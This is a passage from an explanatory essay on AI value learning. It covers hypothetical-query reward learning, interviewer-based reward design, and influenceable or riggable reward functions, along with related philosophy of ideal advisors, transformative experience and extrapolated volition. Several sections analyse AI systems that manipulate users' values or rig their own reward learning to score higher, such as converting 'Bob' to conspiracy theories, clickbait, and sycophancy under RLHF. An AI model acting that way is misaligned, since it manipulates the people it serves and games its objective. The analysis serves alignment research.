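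Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, still think reasons are worth collecting alongside actions. They argue that general questionnaires get incomplete, hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. Many people can express their values only in concrete situations, so it is better to ask why the user made a particular choice, such as deleting a chapter on costs. They also warn against treating every change in a person's answers as an error. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse that order in a pandemic. If the assistant asks her the same question a year apart and gets different answers, it needs information about what else changed.

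### Questions about imagined behaviour

A user can also judge behaviour that has never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical behaviour for the user to judge. This is useful when the real behaviour would be dangerous or too rare to come up on its own.

The method has three steps. First, the system learns a model of how its surroundings work without the user's involvement, for example by trying random actions and recording what happens. Second, it uses the model to generate hypothetical sequences of events, called trajectories, and the user labels each event as good, neutral or unsafe. The system trains several reward models on her labels, then generates new trajectories for her to label, and repeats this until she is satisfied with the reward models. Third, an agent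 plans its actions using the learned reward.

To choose a trajectory $\tau$ to show her, the system maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

$J$ measures how useful the question would be, and $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is according to the system's model of the world. A large $\lambda$ keeps the questions realistic, while a small one allows stranger questions that may teach the system more. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ in turn:

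- The first looks for behaviour on which the reward models disagree most, since her answer will change at least some of them.
- The second looks for behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If she labels it neutral or unsafe, she has caught an opportunity for reward hacking before the agent could exploit it.
- The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, to check that the system has understood what is unsafe.
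- The fourth looks for behaviour unlike anything she has already labelled.

For the flood report, the second kind of question might describe an imaginary draft with 400 citations and no conclusions. The user would reject it, and the assistant would learn this without having to write such a draft.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that asked only about real behaviour never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. The large gap isn't surprising, because the designers set up the task so that real behaviour would rarely reach the trap. In the racing game, realistic questions worked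 best.

All the users in these experiments were programs that looked up answers in a fixed reward function, so they had settled values and answered consistently however strange the question was. Whether human users have settled values matters more for ReQueST than for most methods, because ReQueST deliberately seeks out unusual cases. Reddy and colleagues give the example of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train so that it harms one person instead of several. Ordinary train journeys don't reveal what a user thinks about this, so the question is very informative if she has an answer. If she has never considered it, she may make one up, and the reward model will be trained on her improvised answer as if it were her standard. As a safeguard, Reddy and colleagues suggest that the user can see which cases the reward models are uncertain about and judge whether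 those cases are really ambiguous or just unfamiliar to the system. She would need a way to answer "I don't know", which the three labels don't provide.

### Sixteen minutes with an interviewer

A language model can ask every user follow-up questions that would be too expensive to ask by other means. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a language-model interviewer and tried it on 21 people. Participants watched an agent pick apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner, and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

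The system first showed each person a varied set of examples and asked for a short explanation of each judgement. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others. For example, it might tell someone that they seemed to care whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, then ask whether the agent should also pick up litter. People could revise their earlier answers, and 7 of the 21 went back over them. Finally, the system asked about the examples it was most uncertain about. The conversation took 16 minutes on average. A language model then used the transcript to predict how the same person would label new examples.

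Its predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A version that used only the first set of explanations reached 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels. A network trained on everyone's pooled labels scored 48%, which suggests that people meant different things by respect. Participants mentioned 12 features in total, and only one pair relied on the same set.

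Agreement between participants was correspondingly modest. Blair and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement $P_o$ with the rate $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The participants' kappa was 0.336. If chance alone would make two people agree half the time, that corresponds to agreement on about 67% of examples.

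Blair and colleagues credit the improvement from 59% to 68% to reflection. But the full system also had the person's answers about the most uncertain examples, which the simpler version lacked, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Participants also labelled the test examples after the interview, so the interview may look more accurate partly because it changed the values it was meant to measure. For example, someone who had never thought about litter might have started taking it into account because the interviewer brought it up, and her later labels would then match a transcript that mentions litter.

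Asking each person to also label some examples before the interview, and again a few weeks later, would help separate these possibilities. If the interview clarified an existing standard, its transcript should also predict many of her earlier labels, apart from those she now regards as mistakes. If she just adopted the interviewer's suggestion, the transcript should fit her later labels much better than her earlier ones, and the suggestion's influence might fade. If she adopts the suggestion permanently because she thinks it is right, the interviewer has helped to form a value she now holds.

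## What if the system changes the values it is meant to serve?

An interviewer who mentions litter may accidentally change what a person values. A system can also be rewarded for such a change. An assistant scored on its user's satisfaction can raise its score by serving her values better or by giving her values that are easier to serve. It has an influence incentive whenever changing her values or beliefs would raise its score.

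*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. If it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may also have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating what she likes and feeling satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

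The standard model of a reinforcement learning task, called a Markov decision process, has a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person to the things that can change. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, $\theta_t$ is her state of mind at step $t$, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she evaluates things. An action can move both the world and her state of mind:

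$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. CIRL also used $\theta$, but there it was a fixed fact about the person that the robot had to discover. Once $\theta$ can change, the instruction "maximise her total reward" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which state of mind's reward function to use at each step.

### Converting Bob

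In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He remains one for as long as the system keeps showing them to him, and returns to his natural state if it stops. He evaluates the two actions as follows:

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
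|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system to never show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Converted Bob wants it to always show him conspiracy theories, even if he stops being a conspiracy theorist.

One natural objective is to let Bob evaluate each step as he experiences it, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

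$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Leaving Bob alone for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Converting him costs 100 at the first step, while he still dislikes the material, and earns 100 at every later step, for a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$:

| Steps | Leave him alone | Convert him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Conversion is therefore the best policy for any plan of three steps or more. By natural Bob's values, the ten-step plan is worth −1,000. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because they add up clicks over time, and people click in whatever state of mind they are in.

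The system could instead score every step by the values Bob had at the beginning. Converting him would then lower the score by 100 at each step, with no later gain to make up for it, so the system would leave him alone. But if it starts serving Bob after somebody else has converted him, the same objective makes it optimal to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Reward modelling can have this effect if developers collect a user's judgements once and then train a system on them for a long time. Collecting new judgements might not help, because a converted Bob would repeat the old ones.

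Using a person's initial values doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave those values alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never does anything about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet, he would be miserable and no longer want to be one. By his initial values, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

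### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to natural Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converted, if the plan has three or more steps | Permits influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted, even in a one-step plan | Permits almost any influence |
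| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Can lock in a bad start, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Left alone | Rules out improvement due to the system, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system leaves the course of her values unchanged | Left alone | Forbids nearly everything |
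| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Left alone | Permits quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of her the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Requires the designers to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could arise | Left alone | Forbids nearly everything when the versions disagree |

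Final reward is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it leaves out what they thought before. After one exposure, Bob values that exposure at 100, so even a system that plans only one step ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it. A response earns reward if it has won them over by then, possibly through sycophancy.

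The natural shifts reward lets a person's values develop, but only as they would have without the system. It would suit someone likely to outgrow a bad habit without help. It can't account for the contribution of a good tutor, who helps a student care about something the student would otherwise have ignored.

The constrained version goes further and rejects any plan that alters the course of the person's values. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, only doing nothing qualifies. An assistant under this constraint couldn't write a flood report that made its user care more about drainage, however accurate the report was. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. For example, a news feed has to show something, and the choice of default is partly arbitrary.

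ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ according to state of mind $\theta$. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. A language tutor might well pass if the person would approve of the lessons both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker. In Bob's case, each exposure leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so the system never acts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful policy passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. Each of the other seven objectives can lead to a policy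 that some version of the person considers worse than having no system.

### The same numbers with a different story

Bob's case is an example of what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity, where no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Natural Bob's ideal policy is never to show conspiracy theories, and converted Bob's is always to show them.

Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob and for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. The nudge energises her, and she then values further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with energised Diana, even if it seems obvious to them that the system should listen to natural Bob. Others would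 call the nudging paternalistic.

A rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike, so it can't protect Bob from being converted and also nudge Diana off the couch. Anyone who wants both needs information that isn't in the model. For example, Bob's new values might depend on false beliefs, while Diana's don't.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on this missing information. They reply that designers could never record everything that makes influence legitimate or illegitimate, especially for a system that might affect people's hobbies, travel and politics. They have shown that nobody is likely to write a sufficiently detailed description, but not that such a description would fail to separate Bob from Diana.

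Converted Bob's gain of 100 points at every step might be evidence that conversion is good for him, but only if a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Natural Bob could also protect himself by rating the first exposure at −1,000,000. Converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and this could go on indefinitely.

Another option is to compromise between the two. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. Suppose natural Bob's values get a share $p$ of the weight and converted Bob's get the rest. Showing conspiracy theories is then worth $100 - 200p$ at each step, and doing nothing is worth $110p - 100$. What the system does therefore depends on the choice of weights.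 It leaves Bob alone only if $p$ is above about 0.65, and with equal weights it converts him.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary fixed reward function that depends on the whole history can express any of these objectives, but this gives no reason to prefer one objective to another.

### Planning less far ahead

Real-time reward didn't favour converting Bob in plans of one or two steps. This suggests that training systems not to plan far ahead is a simple precaution. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system with a short horizon can't carry them out during training. Others are possible within the horizon, but they don't gain enough reward in that time to make up for the reward lost at the start.

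Carroll and colleagues prove a result about the opposite case, a long horizon. They consider a person whose values can change only once. If the system can earn a higher average reward from her after the change than it ever could before, then real-time reward favours changing her whenever the horizon is long enough. The gain accumulates at every step, so it eventually exceeds any fixed initial loss.

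A short horizon can also encourage a system to influence users, because it leaves out the later harm. Clickbait gets an immediate click but disillusions the user, who then values later recommendations less. A system that considers only the next step will always choose clickbait, but a longer horizon may lead it to avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to learn how to addict people.

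Carroll and colleagues give an example in which neither extreme is the dangerous one. Leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her costs 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time and eventually becoming negative:

| Steps in the plan | Leave her alone | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
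| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the user's values is optimal only when the system plans 6 to 15 steps ahead. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent this influence would therefore create an incentive for it.

### Asking the right parent

A system can also steer its own objective without changing the user at all, by controlling how it finds out what she values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while they are already acting on it. Their example is a child choosing between becoming a banker, which brings a reward of 10, and a doctor, which brings a reward of 1. The child asks one parent which career is right and treats the answer as final. What she can achieve by choosing whom to ask depends on what she knows about the answers:

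| What the child knows | What her choice of parent affects | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but she doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | The answer in some cases, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor | The answer itself | Riggable |

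Learning is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over all the possible outcomes. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent only finds out what those facts are. For a history $h$ and possible worlds $\mu$, this second condition is

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

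When the parents agree, the right answer is already fixed, and asking either one reveals it. When their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each career whomever she asks, so she can't push the result towards banking. But the parents might still disagree, for example if her mother favours banking and her father favours medicine. In that world, her career depends on which parent she happens to ask, and no fact about the world settles it beforehand.

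Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since an agent can't change the average of facts that are already settled. The converse holds in a looser sense. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected reward function after every complete history and leads to the same optimal behaviour.

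For the child with independent parents, the matching process uses some odd reward functions. Let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the rewards for banking and medicine. In the world where both parents would say banker, the reward is $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$, and in a world where they disagree, it is half of each. If her mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely, and their average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5R_B - 0.5R_D) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5R_B + 0.5R_D) = R_B.$$

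The algebra is correct, but neither parent ever recommended one and a half units of banking minus half a unit of medicine, so the equivalence doesn't make unriggable learning safe. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has an even chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

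Riggable learning can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career she ends up with. A child who knows both parents' answers in advance will still ask her mother, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 she would get as a doctor. Yet by either reward function, she would have scored 1 point more by taking the same career without asking. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where both parents would say doctor. The standard agent avoided asking, so its reward function stayed half banker and half doctor. It went for the money, which it scored at 4.9, although this was worth −0.1 by the doctor reward function that either parent would have given it.

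Questions put to a real user can work like the two parents. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, many students chose the safe bet but set a higher price on the risky one. An assistant that can predict this reversal can control what it learns by asking for either a choice or a price. If one answer is easier to satisfy, the assistant has a reason to ask the question that produces it. And if the user forms her preference only when someone asks, there is no earlier preference for an uninfluenceable process to discover.

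Armstrong and colleagues suggest hypothetical feedback as a remedy, which Everitt and colleagues also discuss. An agent told to maximise whatever reward an envelope contains in an hour's time can write the contents itself. But it gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

This prevents manipulation, but like the natural shifts reward, it also excludes anything the user might learn from the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is a serious drawback when the main reason for learning from the user was that nobody could write down her standard.

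### How far language models move people

An influence incentive matters only if the system can influence people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to argue one side. Everyone then answered a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

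The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the views they reported in the survey. The survey result matters more, because a hurried writer might accept a suggested sentence without believing it. But the survey came straight after the writing task, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasted. The researchers also chose the assistant's opinion, so the experiment shows that a writing assistant can shift its users' views, but not that training on their ratings would lead it to do so.

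Tomašev and colleagues cite later work on the size and persistence of such effects. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was addressing. This figure compares GPT-4 with human persuaders, so it doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may be more persuasive.

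The best evidence that such changes last comes from a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which brief conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is nearly the reverse of Bob's story, since these people already believed a conspiracy theory. A system that served only their initial values might never have started the conversation. Most people would approve of the change, at least if accurate evidence caused it, but the same ability could presumably move people towards conspiracy theories.

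These experiments concern opinions on particular subjects. A person's deeper commitments, such as how much she values candour, may be harder to shift, and a short conversation differs from months with a personal assistant. Studies of social media come closer to long-term use. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But the experiment measured the effect of the whole platform, including other people's posts, so it can't show how much a personal assistant would change someone.

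### Held to an earlier self

An assistant might also hold a user's values in place without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues model this as a loop between a user's values $V$ and her assistant's record of them, $M$. Both are points in a space of possible values. At each step, the assistant moves its record a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards her current values:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

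The assistant's help pulls her towards this record with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls her with strength $w$ towards $E$, the values that would serve her best under present conditions. The full model also includes the influence of her friends and some random exploration. Without these,

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t).$$

Suppose conditions change steadily, so that $E$ moves a distance $v$ at each step. Her values eventually move at the same speed but stay behind by a constant distance. To keep up, the assistant's record must lag $v/\lambda$ behind her, and substituting this into the equation gives

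$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With invented values of $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, a user without an assistant stays 0.1 behind. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a slow learning rate of $\lambda = 0.05$ increases the gap to 0.5. If it learns ten times as fast, the gap is 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed pull towards a user's recorded values risks value lock-in, and that a more adaptive system would reduce that risk.

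In their model, people use the assistant more when its record closely matches their values. They call one possible result a trust trap, in which the user keeps relying on the assistant because the two agree, while both drift further from what her circumstances require. The user of the report assistant might keep getting the cautious style she liked two years ago, and keep liking it partly because she reads nothing else.

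These results come from equations and simulations, with no data from real users. They also depend on the assumption that a user's values should move towards $E$. Someone who keeps her principles while her society becomes crueller also falls behind $E$, and in the model this would be lost utility. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim, and acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

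### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. They object that ParetoUD always accepts inaction and would probably recommend it in most real situations. Their alternative, Constructive Alignment, starts from the view that people have several layers of preferences, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values. It also holds that these layers change over time and that people construct them partly through interaction, including with AI systems.

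Their model resembles a dynamic-reward decision process, but it separates the person's preferences, $\theta_t$, from her beliefs about the world, $b_t$, which Carroll and colleagues combine. It also separates the system's action from the way the system presents information and asks questions, which designers and institutions control. So if a user comes to prefer short reports, the cause could be the assistant's advice or a screen that shows only the first page.

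The system's goal is to maximise its estimate of the person's true experienced well-being over the whole course of events. This covers both how well her life goes and how satisfied she is, and nobody can observe it directly. The system may pursue the estimate only within certain limits. For example, it may not cause too much conflict between layers of preference, as when someone works longer hours to support her family and the hours start to damage family life. If $D_t$ measures the conflict at step $t$, a plan is acceptable only if

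$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ can give less weight to later conflict and $\varepsilon$ is the amount the designers will tolerate. A second limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not reject the course of events when she looks back on it with her final preferences. Kanwal and Tran also want a person's changing values to stay grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and compatible with her power to act for herself.

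Once the system has converted Bob, he looks back and approves, so reflective endorsement permits the conversion for the same reason that final reward does. Inner coherence may not prevent it either, because if his wants, goals, identity and values all change together, they no longer conflict. A system could even reduce conflict by weakening whichever commitment got in the way. Kanwal and Tran would rather revise a practical goal so that it supports a deeper commitment, but giving the deeper layers priority is itself a choice of standard.

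Separating beliefs from preferences is more promising. A limit on false beliefs could stop the system from converting Bob while still allowing it to nudge Diana, a distinction that a rule based only on their ratings can't make. The designers would need a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false. The limit also wouldn't help with Derek, who knows that poetry may make him unhappy and wants to be a poet anyway. Whether to encourage him depends on how his ambition is weighed against his later misery.

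Constructive Alignment therefore still requires designers to choose a standard, and Kanwal and Tran say they are offering a practical approach, not a guarantee of neutrality. Designers have to decide what well-being includes, which influence counts as manipulation and how large $\varepsilon$ should be. They also have to decide whether the person's final preferences should be decisive when the system helped to form them. An idealised judge, better informed and free of the system's influence, might reject Bob's conversion, but the designers would then have to work out what that judge would think.

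## Which version of the user's judgement should count?

The user of the report assistant can give several verdicts on the same draft. She reads it and gives it an eight. Then she learns that the drainage survey it relies on doesn't exist, and she lowers the mark to two. After a year of studying floods and thinking about what a city owes its residents, she might decide that the draft answered the wrong question. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives differ in which version of her, as she changes over time, should judge the draft. Designers must also decide how much she should know and how long she should have thought before judging it.

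The user's present judgement is the easiest to get, because the assistant can ask for it. The judgement she would make if she knew the relevant facts is often easy to defend too. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Most people who knew where the diamond was would say that Fred wants box B, without noticing that they had imagined a better-informed Fred. The user's judgement after long reflection is much harder to pin down, because nobody can check how a year of thought would change her.

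### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers faced the same choice when they tried to explain what makes something good for a person. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 summarises the argument. One proposal is that a thing is good for someone if she wants it, but she may want to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. Another is that her good is what she would want if she knew everything. But someone who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts, and a version of her who knew everything would not want to.

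Peter Railton's 1986 answer was to treat the informed self as an adviser. He held that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The informed self knows the film times, but would still advise the actual person to check them. Connie Rosati later named such views Ideal Advisor theories.

Richard Brandt had proposed a related test in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. The user's liking for drafts that agree with her might fade if she were repeatedly reminded how such drafts had misled her, while her liking for short paragraphs would probably remain.

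A philosopher who defines a person's good this way needs the definition to give a plausible answer in every case, while a designer only needs a method that gets reasonably close to what the user values. An objection can therefore refute the definition without ruling out the method, as crazy88 and the co-author point out.

### Lives that one adviser cannot compare

David Sobel raised the best-known objections in 1994. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice. Choosing the informed self from one date seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their views against each other.

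Sobel also argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. For example, forty years in a monastery would affect how an adviser experienced the life of a gambler. The most plausible fix is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the procedure might drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she would be used to a far richer existence, and might see her ordinary self's life as people see life after severe brain damage. She could then conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

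Rosati doubts that people have reason to listen to such an adviser. In his review of her 1995 article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, but the woman may have none, so she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would.

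Rosati also argues that no adviser could judge between certain lives. A life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity each require a person to develop some feelings and stifle others, so choosing between them changes her tastes, unlike choosing peach ice cream over liquorice. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

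Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser would be puzzling but doesn't show that she is impossible. He adds that the arguments only threaten theories in which the adviser knows everything. An adviser who knows only what the actual person could know stays much closer to that person. Rosati also complains that these theories identify a person with her present motives and so can't address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) answers that those motives include her ideals. The blunt woman may then have a reason to heed her adviser after all, if she would like to be kinder.

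In a comment on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes someone the right judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't regard this as a reason to give him any. He would rather the adviser judged possible lives by his present values, which include some concern for what his future selves will want. He suspects that the adviser who recommends death is treating ordinary life as a loss compared with her own. People typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and an adviser who assessed outcomes directly would not make this mistake.

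These replies work best when learning the missing information wouldn't change the person much. For example, a user can learn that a survey is invented and still be much the same person. The replies work less well for choices that would give her new standards. In those cases, Yudkowsky's suggestion favours the standards she happens to have when she chooses.

### Choosing for someone you have not yet become

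L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about such choices. Becoming a parent may teach a woman something she could not have learned any other way, and may also change what she cares about. Beforehand, she can't know what parenthood would be like for her, so she has no basis for assigning it a value, and she can't assume that her preferences will stay the same. In Paul's most famous example, people are offered the chance to become vampires. Every vampire recommends it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

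One reply is that a person can rely on evidence about others like her. An assistant with good data might predict her satisfaction as a parent better than she could. Paul objects that relying on this evidence would mean setting aside her own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of her life. The prediction also covers only the satisfaction of the person she would become, and Bob was very satisfied after the system converted him to conspiracy theories.

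Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Whichever she chooses, she will later judge that she chose wrongly.

Pettigrew sets out his weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019):

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

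Here $u_i(x)$ is how much her self at time $i$ in life $x$ values that life, and $w_i$ is the weight she gives that self. Suppose that if she married, she would value marriage at 4 and single life at 7, and if she stayed single, she would value single life at 3 and marriage at 8. She would prefer the other life in either case. But if only these later selves count, and count equally, marriage scores higher, by 4 to 3, because the sum includes only the value each self gives to the life she is living.

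As with Bob, the result depends on the scale and the weights. If a point means twice as much to the single woman, her 3 becomes a 6 and she should stay single. An assistant would also need a source for the weights, and it can ask only the user's present self.

### The same arguments in a different order

Another difficulty is that the outcome of long reflection may depend on something as ordinary as the order in which a person reads two writers. One commenter on the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* suspects that he would have different values if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer rather than after.

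An invented case shows how this can happen. A city can afford one new flood wall. It could protect a new estate, where a flood would do the most damage, or an old quarter whose residents the city promised to protect years ago. The user's score is positive if she favours the estate and negative if she favours the old quarter. She starts undecided, at 0. At full weight, the argument about damage adds 2 to her score and the argument about the promise subtracts 2. She gives an argument half weight if it goes against the way she is already leaning.

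If she hears about the damage first, her score rises to 2, and the promise then lowers it only to 1. If she hears about the promise first, she goes to −2 and then to −1. Going over both arguments again, in the same order as before, has this effect:

| Argument heard first | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Promise | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Both versions of her know the same facts and have considered the same arguments. More reflection makes each version more confident and their judgements more different. Someone who waited for her to stop wavering would get a confident answer from either version.

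If we treated her half-weighting as a bias and removed it, both orders would end at 0, which is consistent but gives no verdict. It is also debatable whether the half-weighting is a bias, since a person who never lets an accepted principle affect how she hears the next argument hardly has principles. Calling it a bias is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe.

### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

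Yudkowsky wrote about Fred to introduce a goal for an extremely capable AI. He calls this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish to be. CEV covers all of humanity, but it seems to require some method for extrapolating each individual's volition, which crazy88 and the co-author call Personal CEV.

Extrapolation can correct for feelings a person hopes to outgrow, as well as for factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but in truth he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

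The designers have to define what Yudkowsky calls the dynamic, the procedure that takes a model of Fred's mind and returns what Fred would want. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists three ways to extend a mind: more knowledge, more arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. The last raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. In his LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky describes the basic step as separating what a person ultimately wants from what he believes, replacing his beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and rerunning his decision. This resolves the bleach example, but Mindermann and Armstrong showed that the designers can't work out from behaviour alone where a person's values end and the rest of his thinking begins.

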